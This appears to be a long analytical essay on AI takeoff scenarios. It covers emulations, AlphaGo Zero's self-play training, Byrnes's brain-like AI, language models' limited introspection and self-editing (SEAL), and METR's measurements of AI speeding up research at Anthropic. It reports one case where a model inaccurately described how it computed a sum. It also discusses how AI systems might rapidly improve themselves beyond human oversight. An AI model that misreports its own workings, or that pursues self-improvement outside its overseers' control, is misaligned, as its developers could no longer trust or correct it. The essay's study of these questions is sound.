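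A large enough population of fast emulated experts could reach Bostrom's end point for a takeoff, a system that vastly exceeds all of humanity combined, in any work that consists mainly of thinking. If a takeoff has to produce a better kind of mind, it is fair to object that this is not one, because no single emulation becomes cleverer than the person it copies. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's scenario was "just more of the same but faster", and not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

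Shulman's argument is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that only a self-rewriting program could cause a hard takeoff. The argument depends on emulation being possible, on a large hardware overhang, and on the engineers finding enough improvements in software alone. Hanson's forecast doesn't count against the claim, because the transition he predicts takes years.

Shulman also expected the emulations to build other kinds of AI. He asked Hanson to imagine studying the field for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each ran a thousand times as fast as a person. He then asked whether Hanson would really be unable to write a superhuman AI by hand within a month. The copies would do about 83 million years of work in that month. The AI they wrote might well be a seed AI, but the rapid change would have started before it existed.

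## Small learning programs that never edit their code: AlphaGo Zero and Byrnes's brain-like AI

Shulman's emulated engineers would start with everything their human originals had learned. A program can instead start with almost no knowledge and learn without changing its code. In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had gone from random moves to superhuman play at the board game Go in three days. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, expects that a small learning program will eventually do something similar in every subject.

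### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability, p, for each possible move and a value, v, between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The network's weights are random at first, so both outputs are initially useless.

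Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that the network favours or that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position the program has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program chooses among the moves it explored most.

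Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search keeps finding good positions after it and uses 960 of the 1,600 simulations on it. The search's probability for the move, π, is then 60%. This is usually a better guide than the network's probability, because the search examines what could happen after the move.

The program plays both sides of every game. When a game ends, it stores each position with the search probabilities and the result, z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The training code then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

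l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures the error in predicting the winner. The term −π·log p gets smaller as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and c‖θ‖² penalizes large weights, which helps keep the network from memorizing games. In the example, the network's probability for the move rises above 10%. The next search therefore starts with better probabilities and finds better moves, which the network then learns.

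After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and took its place if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next training games. In the broad sense, this is recursive self-improvement, since each better player helps produce an even better one. Yampolskiy would call it only "self-improvement", because the algorithm stays fixed.

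### Three days and forty days

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict human experts' moves. That network played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. By then AlphaGo Zero had found many standard human tactics for itself, and it later preferred some corner sequences that professionals had not known.

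A second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and lasted 40 days, in which the program played 29 million games. The result beat AlphaGo Master, a version that had won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. DeepMind rated its programs on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning:

| Program | How it learned | Rating |
|---|---|---|
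| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | As AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and hand-designed features | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

The search procedure, which people wrote and the program never changed, added more than 2,100 points. People also supplied the rules of Go, the scoring method, a network whose input matched the grid of the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its meaning. They chose the architecture, the formula for l and the 55% threshold. Between the two runs, they enlarged the network and retuned the search with an automatic method.

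These choices made a large difference. When the researchers compared networks trained on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining move prediction and position evaluation in one network added about 600 more. A seed AI is supposed to discover such improvements to its own design, but AlphaGo Zero had no way to search for them.

The three days also don't include the years people spent finding the method. They measure how long training took once the design was ready, which depended on hardware. The first run produced 4.9 million games. If an average game lasted 200 moves, playing them one after another at 0.4 seconds a move would have taken over 12 years, so DeepMind must have played roughly 1,500 at a time. AlphaGo Zero used four specialized chips in its matches, which would not have been enough to train it that quickly.

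### Yudkowsky and Hanson on one board game

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the result as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than its predecessors even though it used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. A single laboratory had built it, and its design was simpler than theirs.

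Yudkowsky had argued for fast progress mainly from self-improvement, but he now wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any of them, because people had improved and simplified the architecture. He admitted he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress.

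He also acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. But he pointed out that people had the same rules and board and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. If AI had to be slow, narrow and dependent on a large market until the very end, he thought, a program without general intelligence should not have done so well.

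Hanson replied that he still doubted one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software consists of complicated combinations of such tools. He argued that finding another tool is little evidence of whether a few of them will ever be enough for general intelligence.

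Yudkowsky gives good evidence against the idea that a program must rewrite itself to improve quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later estimated from the learning curve that between its 15th and 40th hours of training, with its code unchanged, AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. In his reply, Hanson does not dispute that the program improved quickly without rewriting itself, and he gives no reason to think that self-rewriting would have been necessary.

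His reply is a stronger objection to treating the result as a small example of a takeoff, because a takeoff has to involve general ability. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and score every game with certainty. Someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played about 34 times as many in three days. A program could not learn to run a company or test a drug that quickly unless it had an equally good simulator or needed far fewer attempts.

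In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also said what would change his mind, listing large single innovations that greatly improve a system and important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. AlphaGo Zero arguably included such innovations, since each change to the network added about 600 Elo points, but they improved play only at Go. Daniel Kokotajlo later made much the same case in a comment under Yudkowsky's post, using GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models with a simple design and a much wider range of tasks.

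### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes (2025) addresses general intelligence directly in *Foom & Doom 1*, the first of two posts, arguing that it has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he considers a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, and one brain design has been enough for people to invent farming, science and computers.

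Byrnes imagines programmers writing the learning algorithm and letting it acquire its own knowledge, rather than emulating a brain. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run such an AI at human level and speed, and could also train it, given many months. The memo on emulation estimated that running one emulated person would take 20,000 powerful AI chips. Both figures are rough, but the gap between them shows how much Byrnes's forecast depends on the algorithm being far simpler than the brain tissue that runs it.

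Byrnes expects zero to 30 person-years of further research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every subject. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, the same stretch takes millions of person-years.

One reason is that Byrnes expects very little work on individual subjects to be needed. A person can learn to operate a new kind of robot by remote control within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain first. He thinks one AI design could likewise learn robotics, law or engineering as needed.

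The other main reason is that most of the difficulty would come before the AI reached human level. Language models become useful early by imitating human text, but an AI that learned as the brain does would have to start from nothing. Until it understood a great deal, existing AI would do better at everything it could do, and few people would notice it. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Once an AI could learn as well as a person, its developers could also give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or copy it. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

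Byrnes's argument hardly depends on self-improvement. In terms of Bostrom's equation, he expects recalcitrance to be so low after the discovery that progress would be fast even if research effort stayed the same. He accepts that the AI would eventually become very good at AI research and might speed things up, but thinks this would only shorten the end of an already short process. By then, he argues, the AI would already be good at everything else, so the decisive change would have happened. He disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who put much more weight on AI doing AI research.

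### Two years or one week

Byrnes estimates that the new kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years. At the low end, this would happen during a single training run, perhaps within a week. He thinks developers who deliberately went slowly might add months, but not years. Separately from the length of the takeoff, he estimates that this kind of AI will probably be discovered in 5 to 25 years.

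Byrnes starts the two-year count before the AI reaches human level, so only the last part of the period would be the takeoff, and the figure alone doesn't make this a soft takeoff. How short that part could be depends on how long a training run takes. He estimates a couple of weeks to go from random connections to the level of an adult. Fitting 20 years of growing up into two weeks means learning about 520 times faster, which he expects to come from faster processing, many copies learning in parallel, and wasting less time than people do.

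If a training run takes two weeks, a takeoff lasting a few weeks can include only one or two runs. The AI would have to continue past human level in the same run that first reached it, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, or in the next run. If the developers needed ten more runs, these would take about five months, even if the developers didn't stop to think between runs. Byrnes's assumptions therefore allow a hard takeoff but do not guarantee one.

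### The objections to Byrnes

Greenblatt was the main critic in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expected a weaker version of the new method to come first and to need far more computing power. He thought developers would combine it with language models and get useful results from it long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group built powerful AI. He estimated that the takeoff would last roughly six months to a few years.

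He also doubted that a simple core could be perfected quickly. He wrote that someone could explain the central ideas of a modern language model in 30 pages, but making them work so well had taken many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the human range, counting the field's whole history rather than a single training run. The new method might start out a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap could take a long time.

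Byrnes agreed that early versions would work badly, but said they would also fail to do anything impressive, so the slow part would come before the period he was describing. He doubted that imitation would help them. For example, if Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat that question in similar situations would probably get in the way of her learning.

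He also suggested that language models might be to the new AI what earlier Go programs were to AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that this comparison supported a different forecast, in which language models first automate much human work and a new method then overtakes them over a year or two, using enormous computing power. The criticism is fair, because DeepMind had plenty of hardware and strong earlier programs to build on, so AlphaGo's history is a poor guide to what a small team could do with a few chips.

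Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful parts, perhaps 20. Researchers might find a few, get a mediocre general AI, and then need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but a person copying a finished one piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place. The idea of a missing component also came up in the 2008 debate. The reply shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that AI researchers would find the parts in an order that produces one.

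A third objection was that even a correct algorithm would need years of upbringing. Byrnes pointed to children who teach themselves from books, and to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language without having learned one. He thought some simulated environments and internet access would probably be enough. His critic observed that the self-taught children had still grown up among people and books, and that language had probably taken humanity centuries or millennia to develop. If the AI needed long experience of that kind, two weeks would be too short.

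Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree partly about how much hardware the method will need when it first works. Greenblatt estimated that a system like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. If the first human-level version trained on ten chips, 300 times as many would be 3,000, which a large AI company already has. If it needed an entire data centre, the company would have to build more data centres or wait for better algorithms. As with emulations, the same program could take off quickly or slowly, depending on how many chips were available when it arrived.

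Byrnes expected people to find the algorithm, using language models only as research tools, much like a search engine. If language models found it instead, the process would include recursive self-improvement, but still no program would rewrite itself. Byrnes considered this possibility and said he was not sure it mattered to him, because he was mainly concerned with what would happen after the discovery.

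Nobody has found Byrnes's algorithm, so his scenario is only as plausible as his assumptions about the brain. AlphaGo Zero was built, but it could only play Go.

### Small, self-understanding and self-rewriting

In the familiar story of a seed AI, a small program understands its own code and rewrites it. These are three separate properties, and the programs discussed so far combine them in different ways:

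| Program | Is its code small? | Does it understand its code? | Does it rewrite its code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's planned seed AI | No, it has many hand-built modules | Yes | Yes |
| Gödel machine | It can be | It can reason from a full description | Yes, after a proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold is, but the model's weights are not | Partly | Only the scaffold |
| AlphaGo Zero | Fairly, apart from its learned weights | No | No |
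| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Yes, apart from what it learns | Not at first | It does not need to |

A program can rewrite its code with little understanding of it, as Eurisko often did when it introduced bugs. If Byrnes's AI learned enough computer science, it might be able to read its own learning algorithm and explain every line, even while its developers prevented it from editing the code.

Smallness has no fixed connection with either ability, and "small" can describe the algorithm, the team or the hardware. AlphaGo Zero had a fairly simple learning procedure, but DeepMind needed a lot of hardware to train it in three days. Byrnes expects a short algorithm, a small team and only a few chips. A short program can be quick to write and easy to copy, but its speed of learning depends on how much experience it needs and how fast its developers can supply it. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because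 its games were quick to play and easy to score, and editing its own code would not have made them shorter.

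## Large language models: why a trained network fits neither description

AlphaGo Zero's code stayed fixed while its weights changed. Large language models work the same way. A fairly short program trains them, and nearly all their abilities lie in the resulting weights. Luzr, a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, expected something close to this of a mostly learned mind. Luzr thought its code would be "relatively small and already pretty well optimized", so the AI would gain little by changing it. Luzr also thought the AI might be almost unable to reorganise its vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Luzr thought people were in a similar position, since they nearly understood a single neuron but were far from understanding the whole network.

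### A short program and a trillion numbers

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Programmers write the code that defines and trains the network. In nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, this code is about 600 lines long. By comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion weights.

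An AI company's code is much longer than Karpathy's, because it also has to prepare the text and coordinate thousands of chips. Even if that code were a million lines long, Kimi K2 Thinking would have a million weights for every line. The code is small enough for a programmer to study, but without the weights it produces only random text.

Luzr underestimated how much anyone could gain by improving the code. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how researchers keep looking for "compute multipliers", better algorithms and architectures that have the same effect as more computing power. People had not already found all the good ones, so an AI that could find more would have many improvements left to make.

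### Why reading the weights explains so little

A programmer can state the purpose of a line of source code that turns on the heating below 18 degrees. A weight of 0.013 between a unit in a network's twelfth layer and another in its thirteenth is harder to explain. Its effect depends on what activates the first unit, which involves all the earlier layers, and on what later layers do with the second unit's output. Training favours weights that predict text well, whether or not each unit stands for one idea. In practice, a unit often responds to several unrelated things, and an idea usually involves many units.

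A language model also cannot simply read its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call it infeasible to put them in a model's input text. If each weight took three tokens to write out, a trillion weights would fill three trillion tokens, and a model that could take in a million tokens at once would need three million passes to read them. It could instead use software to analyse the file of weights, as human researchers do, but then it would be studying itself from the outside.

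Researchers learn more by watching which units become active as a network runs. According to a 2026 review of this work by Zhang and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity that differ between names a model has learned facts about and names it hasn't. By changing these patterns, they could make the model invent facts more or less often. This explains a mechanism, but only for a small part of what the model does.

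A language model may have no access to the mechanisms that produce its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, instead of the two paths it had used.

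Other experiments have had more mixed results. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first had some information about itself that the second lacked. Song and colleagues disputed this after testing 21 models on grammar and finding that the models predicted their own judgments no better than a similar model could. They proposed counting self-knowledge as introspection only if it is more reliable than outside observation or takes less computation.

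Even when a model can detect something about its own state, it may be unable to act on it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to notice when researchers had inserted extra activity into their networks, but the models still could not resist its effects. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic identified what they call a "J-space" inside a model, which they describe as a workspace the model uses to monitor itself, recognise risks and reason through several steps before it answers. That would be more than imitation of how people talk about themselves, but it is still far from being able to identify which of its weights to change.

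### What complete self-knowledge would require

Zhang and colleagues base their proposed introspection threshold on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene proved that for any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns a piece of text into a program that prints that text, then e is a program that prints its own source code. Such programs can be a single line long.

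To get a program that improves itself, the paper combines three steps:

f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T

From right to left, f_T simulates a program for a limited number of steps, V scores the result, and M modifies the program based on the score. Kleene's theorem guarantees a program that does all this to its own code. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with this structure can turn into any other program through a series of edits. Conversely, they prove that a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a full description of itself and some means of reading and using it.

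For a language model, the description would have to cover the weights. Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed models can access and control their own weights. They call models' present abilities "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. If a model relied on an approximate description of its weights, errors might build up with each round of changes.

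By this standard, language models do not understand themselves as a seed AI is supposed to. But the standard is very demanding. A program may be able to make many useful changes to itself with much less than the complete description it would need to change every part.

### Training works from the outside

During training, a separate program adjusts the weights. Suppose a model reads "the cat sat on the" and gives "mat", the actual next word, a probability of 0.25. The training code measures the error as

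L = −log p

where p is the probability of the correct token. Here L is about 1.39. The code then works out how much L would change if each weight w were slightly larger, and makes the adjustment

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, scales the size of the step. If w is 0.50, the slope ∂L/∂w is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The training code updates every weight this way, and repeats the process over an enormous amount of text. A model may become a very good programmer this way, but it doesn't use that skill to choose the adjustments.

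Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training code makes successful attempts more likely. The model's answers affect how its weights change, but the model still does not choose the changes.

Editing the training code has no immediate effect on a finished model. If a programmer lowers the learning rate η from 0.01 to 0.005, the model's weights stay the same. The edit matters only when someone trains the model further or starts a new run, which can take months for a large model. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to edit the code it was running on, and could benefit as soon as it loaded the new version. A language model can also gain quickly from a better scaffold or faster software for running it, but neither changes its weights.

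### Models that help to change their own weights

Zweiger and colleagues gave a model more influence over its own training. In their system, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit", which can include training examples and settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary training code then carries out the self-edit. The researchers compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam to make them easier to learn from.

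The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The model read a short passage and wrote a list of its implications. The code trained a small set of additional weights on the passage and the list, then tested the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text again.

A second loop trained the model to write better self-edits. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers tested each one three times. They kept the best self-edit for each passage and trained the model to produce others like it. One round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two powerful chips.

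| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the second loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Two rounds of practice thus made a small model's notes at least as useful to it as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. But the untrained model scored 49.4%, above SEAL's 47.0%, when the researchers asked it to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing what followed from it. With that instruction, the first round of practice raised the score to 55.3% and the second only to 55.6%, so the gains show no sign of building on one another.

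A second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a model with about a billion weights. The model chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples, such as rotating them, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After practice on 11 puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer on eight new puzzles, compared with 20% before practice. With human-designed settings, the model solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that it could solve with such settings.

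In both experiments, people supplied the second loop, the tests and the procedure for changing the weights. The model wrote the lesson without knowing which weights the lesson would change, so it did less than a program that redesigns itself would.

### What the models forgot

Training a network on new material can make it worse at what it learned earlier, because many skills depend on the same weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues tested for it by giving SEAL a series of passages, updating its weights after each one, and then asking it about the earlier passages again. Its accuracy on those gradually fell but did not collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent forgetting, so the result applies only to training without one.

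Later work suggests that developers can reduce the damage. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), forgetting occurs when a model's behaviour drifts on the kind of text it first learned from. Training on some of that text alongside the new material greatly reduces forgetting, and the model can generate a substitute if the original text is unavailable. The network also needs enough spare capacity. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task, so they provide little evidence about a very large model that updates itself hundreds of times.

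*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model helps choose what it rehearses. Before an update, the researchers freeze a copy of the model. The copy writes questions and answers for selected older tasks, and the researchers mix these with the new examples. The updated model keeps more of its old abilities and still learns the new task. The paper warns that when accuracy is averaged, a gain in one subject may hide a decline in another.

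Rehearsal is risky if repeated over many generations of models. Zhang and colleagues explain that models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety and get worse, which is called model collapse. A program that edits readable code can save the old version and inspect each change. A developer can save a model's old weights too, but has to test the updated model to find out what the update damaged.

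### From two seconds to twelve hours

Language models have improved quickly, but not at the speed of a hard takeoff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

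| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the GPT-5 figure from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the last two from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The time horizon doubled about 14 times between the first and last models, or once every six months for seven years.

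The latest figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

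The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. But equal multiples of task length do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

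Progress in mathematics also took years. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, and the best model solved about 7% of them. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Within about another year, AI was solving research problems that had been open for decades.

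Models are weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The six included two of the strongest models available, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

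It is hard to say when a takeoff would start because models' abilities are uneven. They already surpass most experts in some kinds of mathematics but have not caught up with an ordinary employee in other work. Most of the progress recorded so far is therefore an approach to human level, not a takeoff.

### Whether a slow rise can turn into a fast one

If time horizons doubled every four months, ten more doublings would take over three years. To fit into 20 days, they would have to come about 60 times as fast, which is far faster than any rate recorded so far.

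But explosive growth also starts slowly. With a growth exponent of r = 2 and k = 0.7 per year, the first doubling takes almost nine months and the tenth about 12 hours. Someone who had seen only the first two or three doublings would have no experience of growth as fast as the tenth.

The shape of the curve offers some evidence against this. When METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, exponential growth (r = 1) fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve of the kind that r = 2 produces. But people did nearly all the AI research in those years, so the fit can't rule out faster growth once models do much of the work. There are already signs of a change. Cotra reports that METR found progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

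### Building a successor without understanding oneself

Models can contribute to AI research even if they never understand their own weights. Human researchers have produced every generation of language models without being able to explain the previous one's weights. They change the code or the training data, train a small version, compare the results, and use the best ideas in a larger run. A model with the same skills could do the same. If the new run started from random weights, understanding the old ones in detail might not help much.

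SEAL provides modest evidence for the view in the 2008 comments that the "self" in self-improvement is unimportant. On single passages, Qwen2.5-7B learned almost as much from notes by GPT-4.1 as from notes it had practised writing itself. Zweiger and colleagues also point out that one model could write the self-edits while another learned from them.

The introspection theorem does not rule out this route, because it applies to a self-contained program that can change every part of itself, and a model that trains a successor uses outside data, chips and tests. Zhang and colleagues note that models often stop improving after a few rounds when they revise their work without outside checks, but AI developers already have such checks for programming and mathematics.

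Understanding the weights could still make progress faster. Researchers have developed ways to find and edit the weights behind individual facts, and a model that could do the same for a whole skill might improve itself in minutes, without a new training run. Nobody has shown that this is possible for skills as broad as research or programming.

A model that cannot do this needs good research judgment instead, because it has to choose which experiments are worth running and recognise whether a new model is really better. In one of METR's tests, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

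## AI companies that use their models to build the next ones, 2025 and 2026

AI companies already use their current models for whatever parts of AI research the models can do, and people do the rest. This is recursive self-improvement without a seed AI. In November 2026, METR, an outside organization, published an estimate of how fast this process was moving at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

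### The loop inside a company

Suppose a researcher thinks a model would learn mathematics faster if its training began with easier problems. She describes the idea to the company's best model, which writes the code, starts a few small training runs, fixes whatever breaks and reports the results. Other copies of the model write practice problems for training the next model. The researcher and her colleagues decide which results to believe. Every so often, the company combines its best ideas in one large training run and gives the new model to its staff, who repeat the process with a better assistant.

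When a company uses a model to build the next one, the old model stays unchanged, and the company improves as a system of staff, chips, code and models. Sienicki and Sienicki read Good as describing feedback through technology that need not involve one program rewriting itself, and that reading fits such a company well.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only about its predecessor.

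### How much of the research models do

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, collects some of the companies' own figures. Its many authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the paper, Anthropic reported in August that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

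Anthropic has published other measures. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

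These numbers don't measure how fast research goes. Engineers at Anthropic now produce about eight times as many lines of code a day as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. An engineer who used to spend half her week writing code, and now writes it eight times as fast, finishes the same work in 56% of the time. She therefore gets 1.8 times as much done, or less if she has to spend longer checking code she didn't write.

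In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of its employees provided little evidence, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, since other evidence indicated that the model could not do research in the key fields.

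### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fuller study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models.

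Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They fitted one line to the scores of Anthropic's models from before October 2025 and another to the scores of later models. The second line was 1.9 times as steep, which means scores were rising nearly twice as fast.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
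|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR thought the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. These results cover only well-specified tasks, and METR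 was unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that training computation had not started to grow faster, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. One researcher told METR that people used to skip an experiment if it took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though staff described "signs of life".

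Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR's team did not all agree about the doubling. According to Bot Mutiny, one member received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's contribution.

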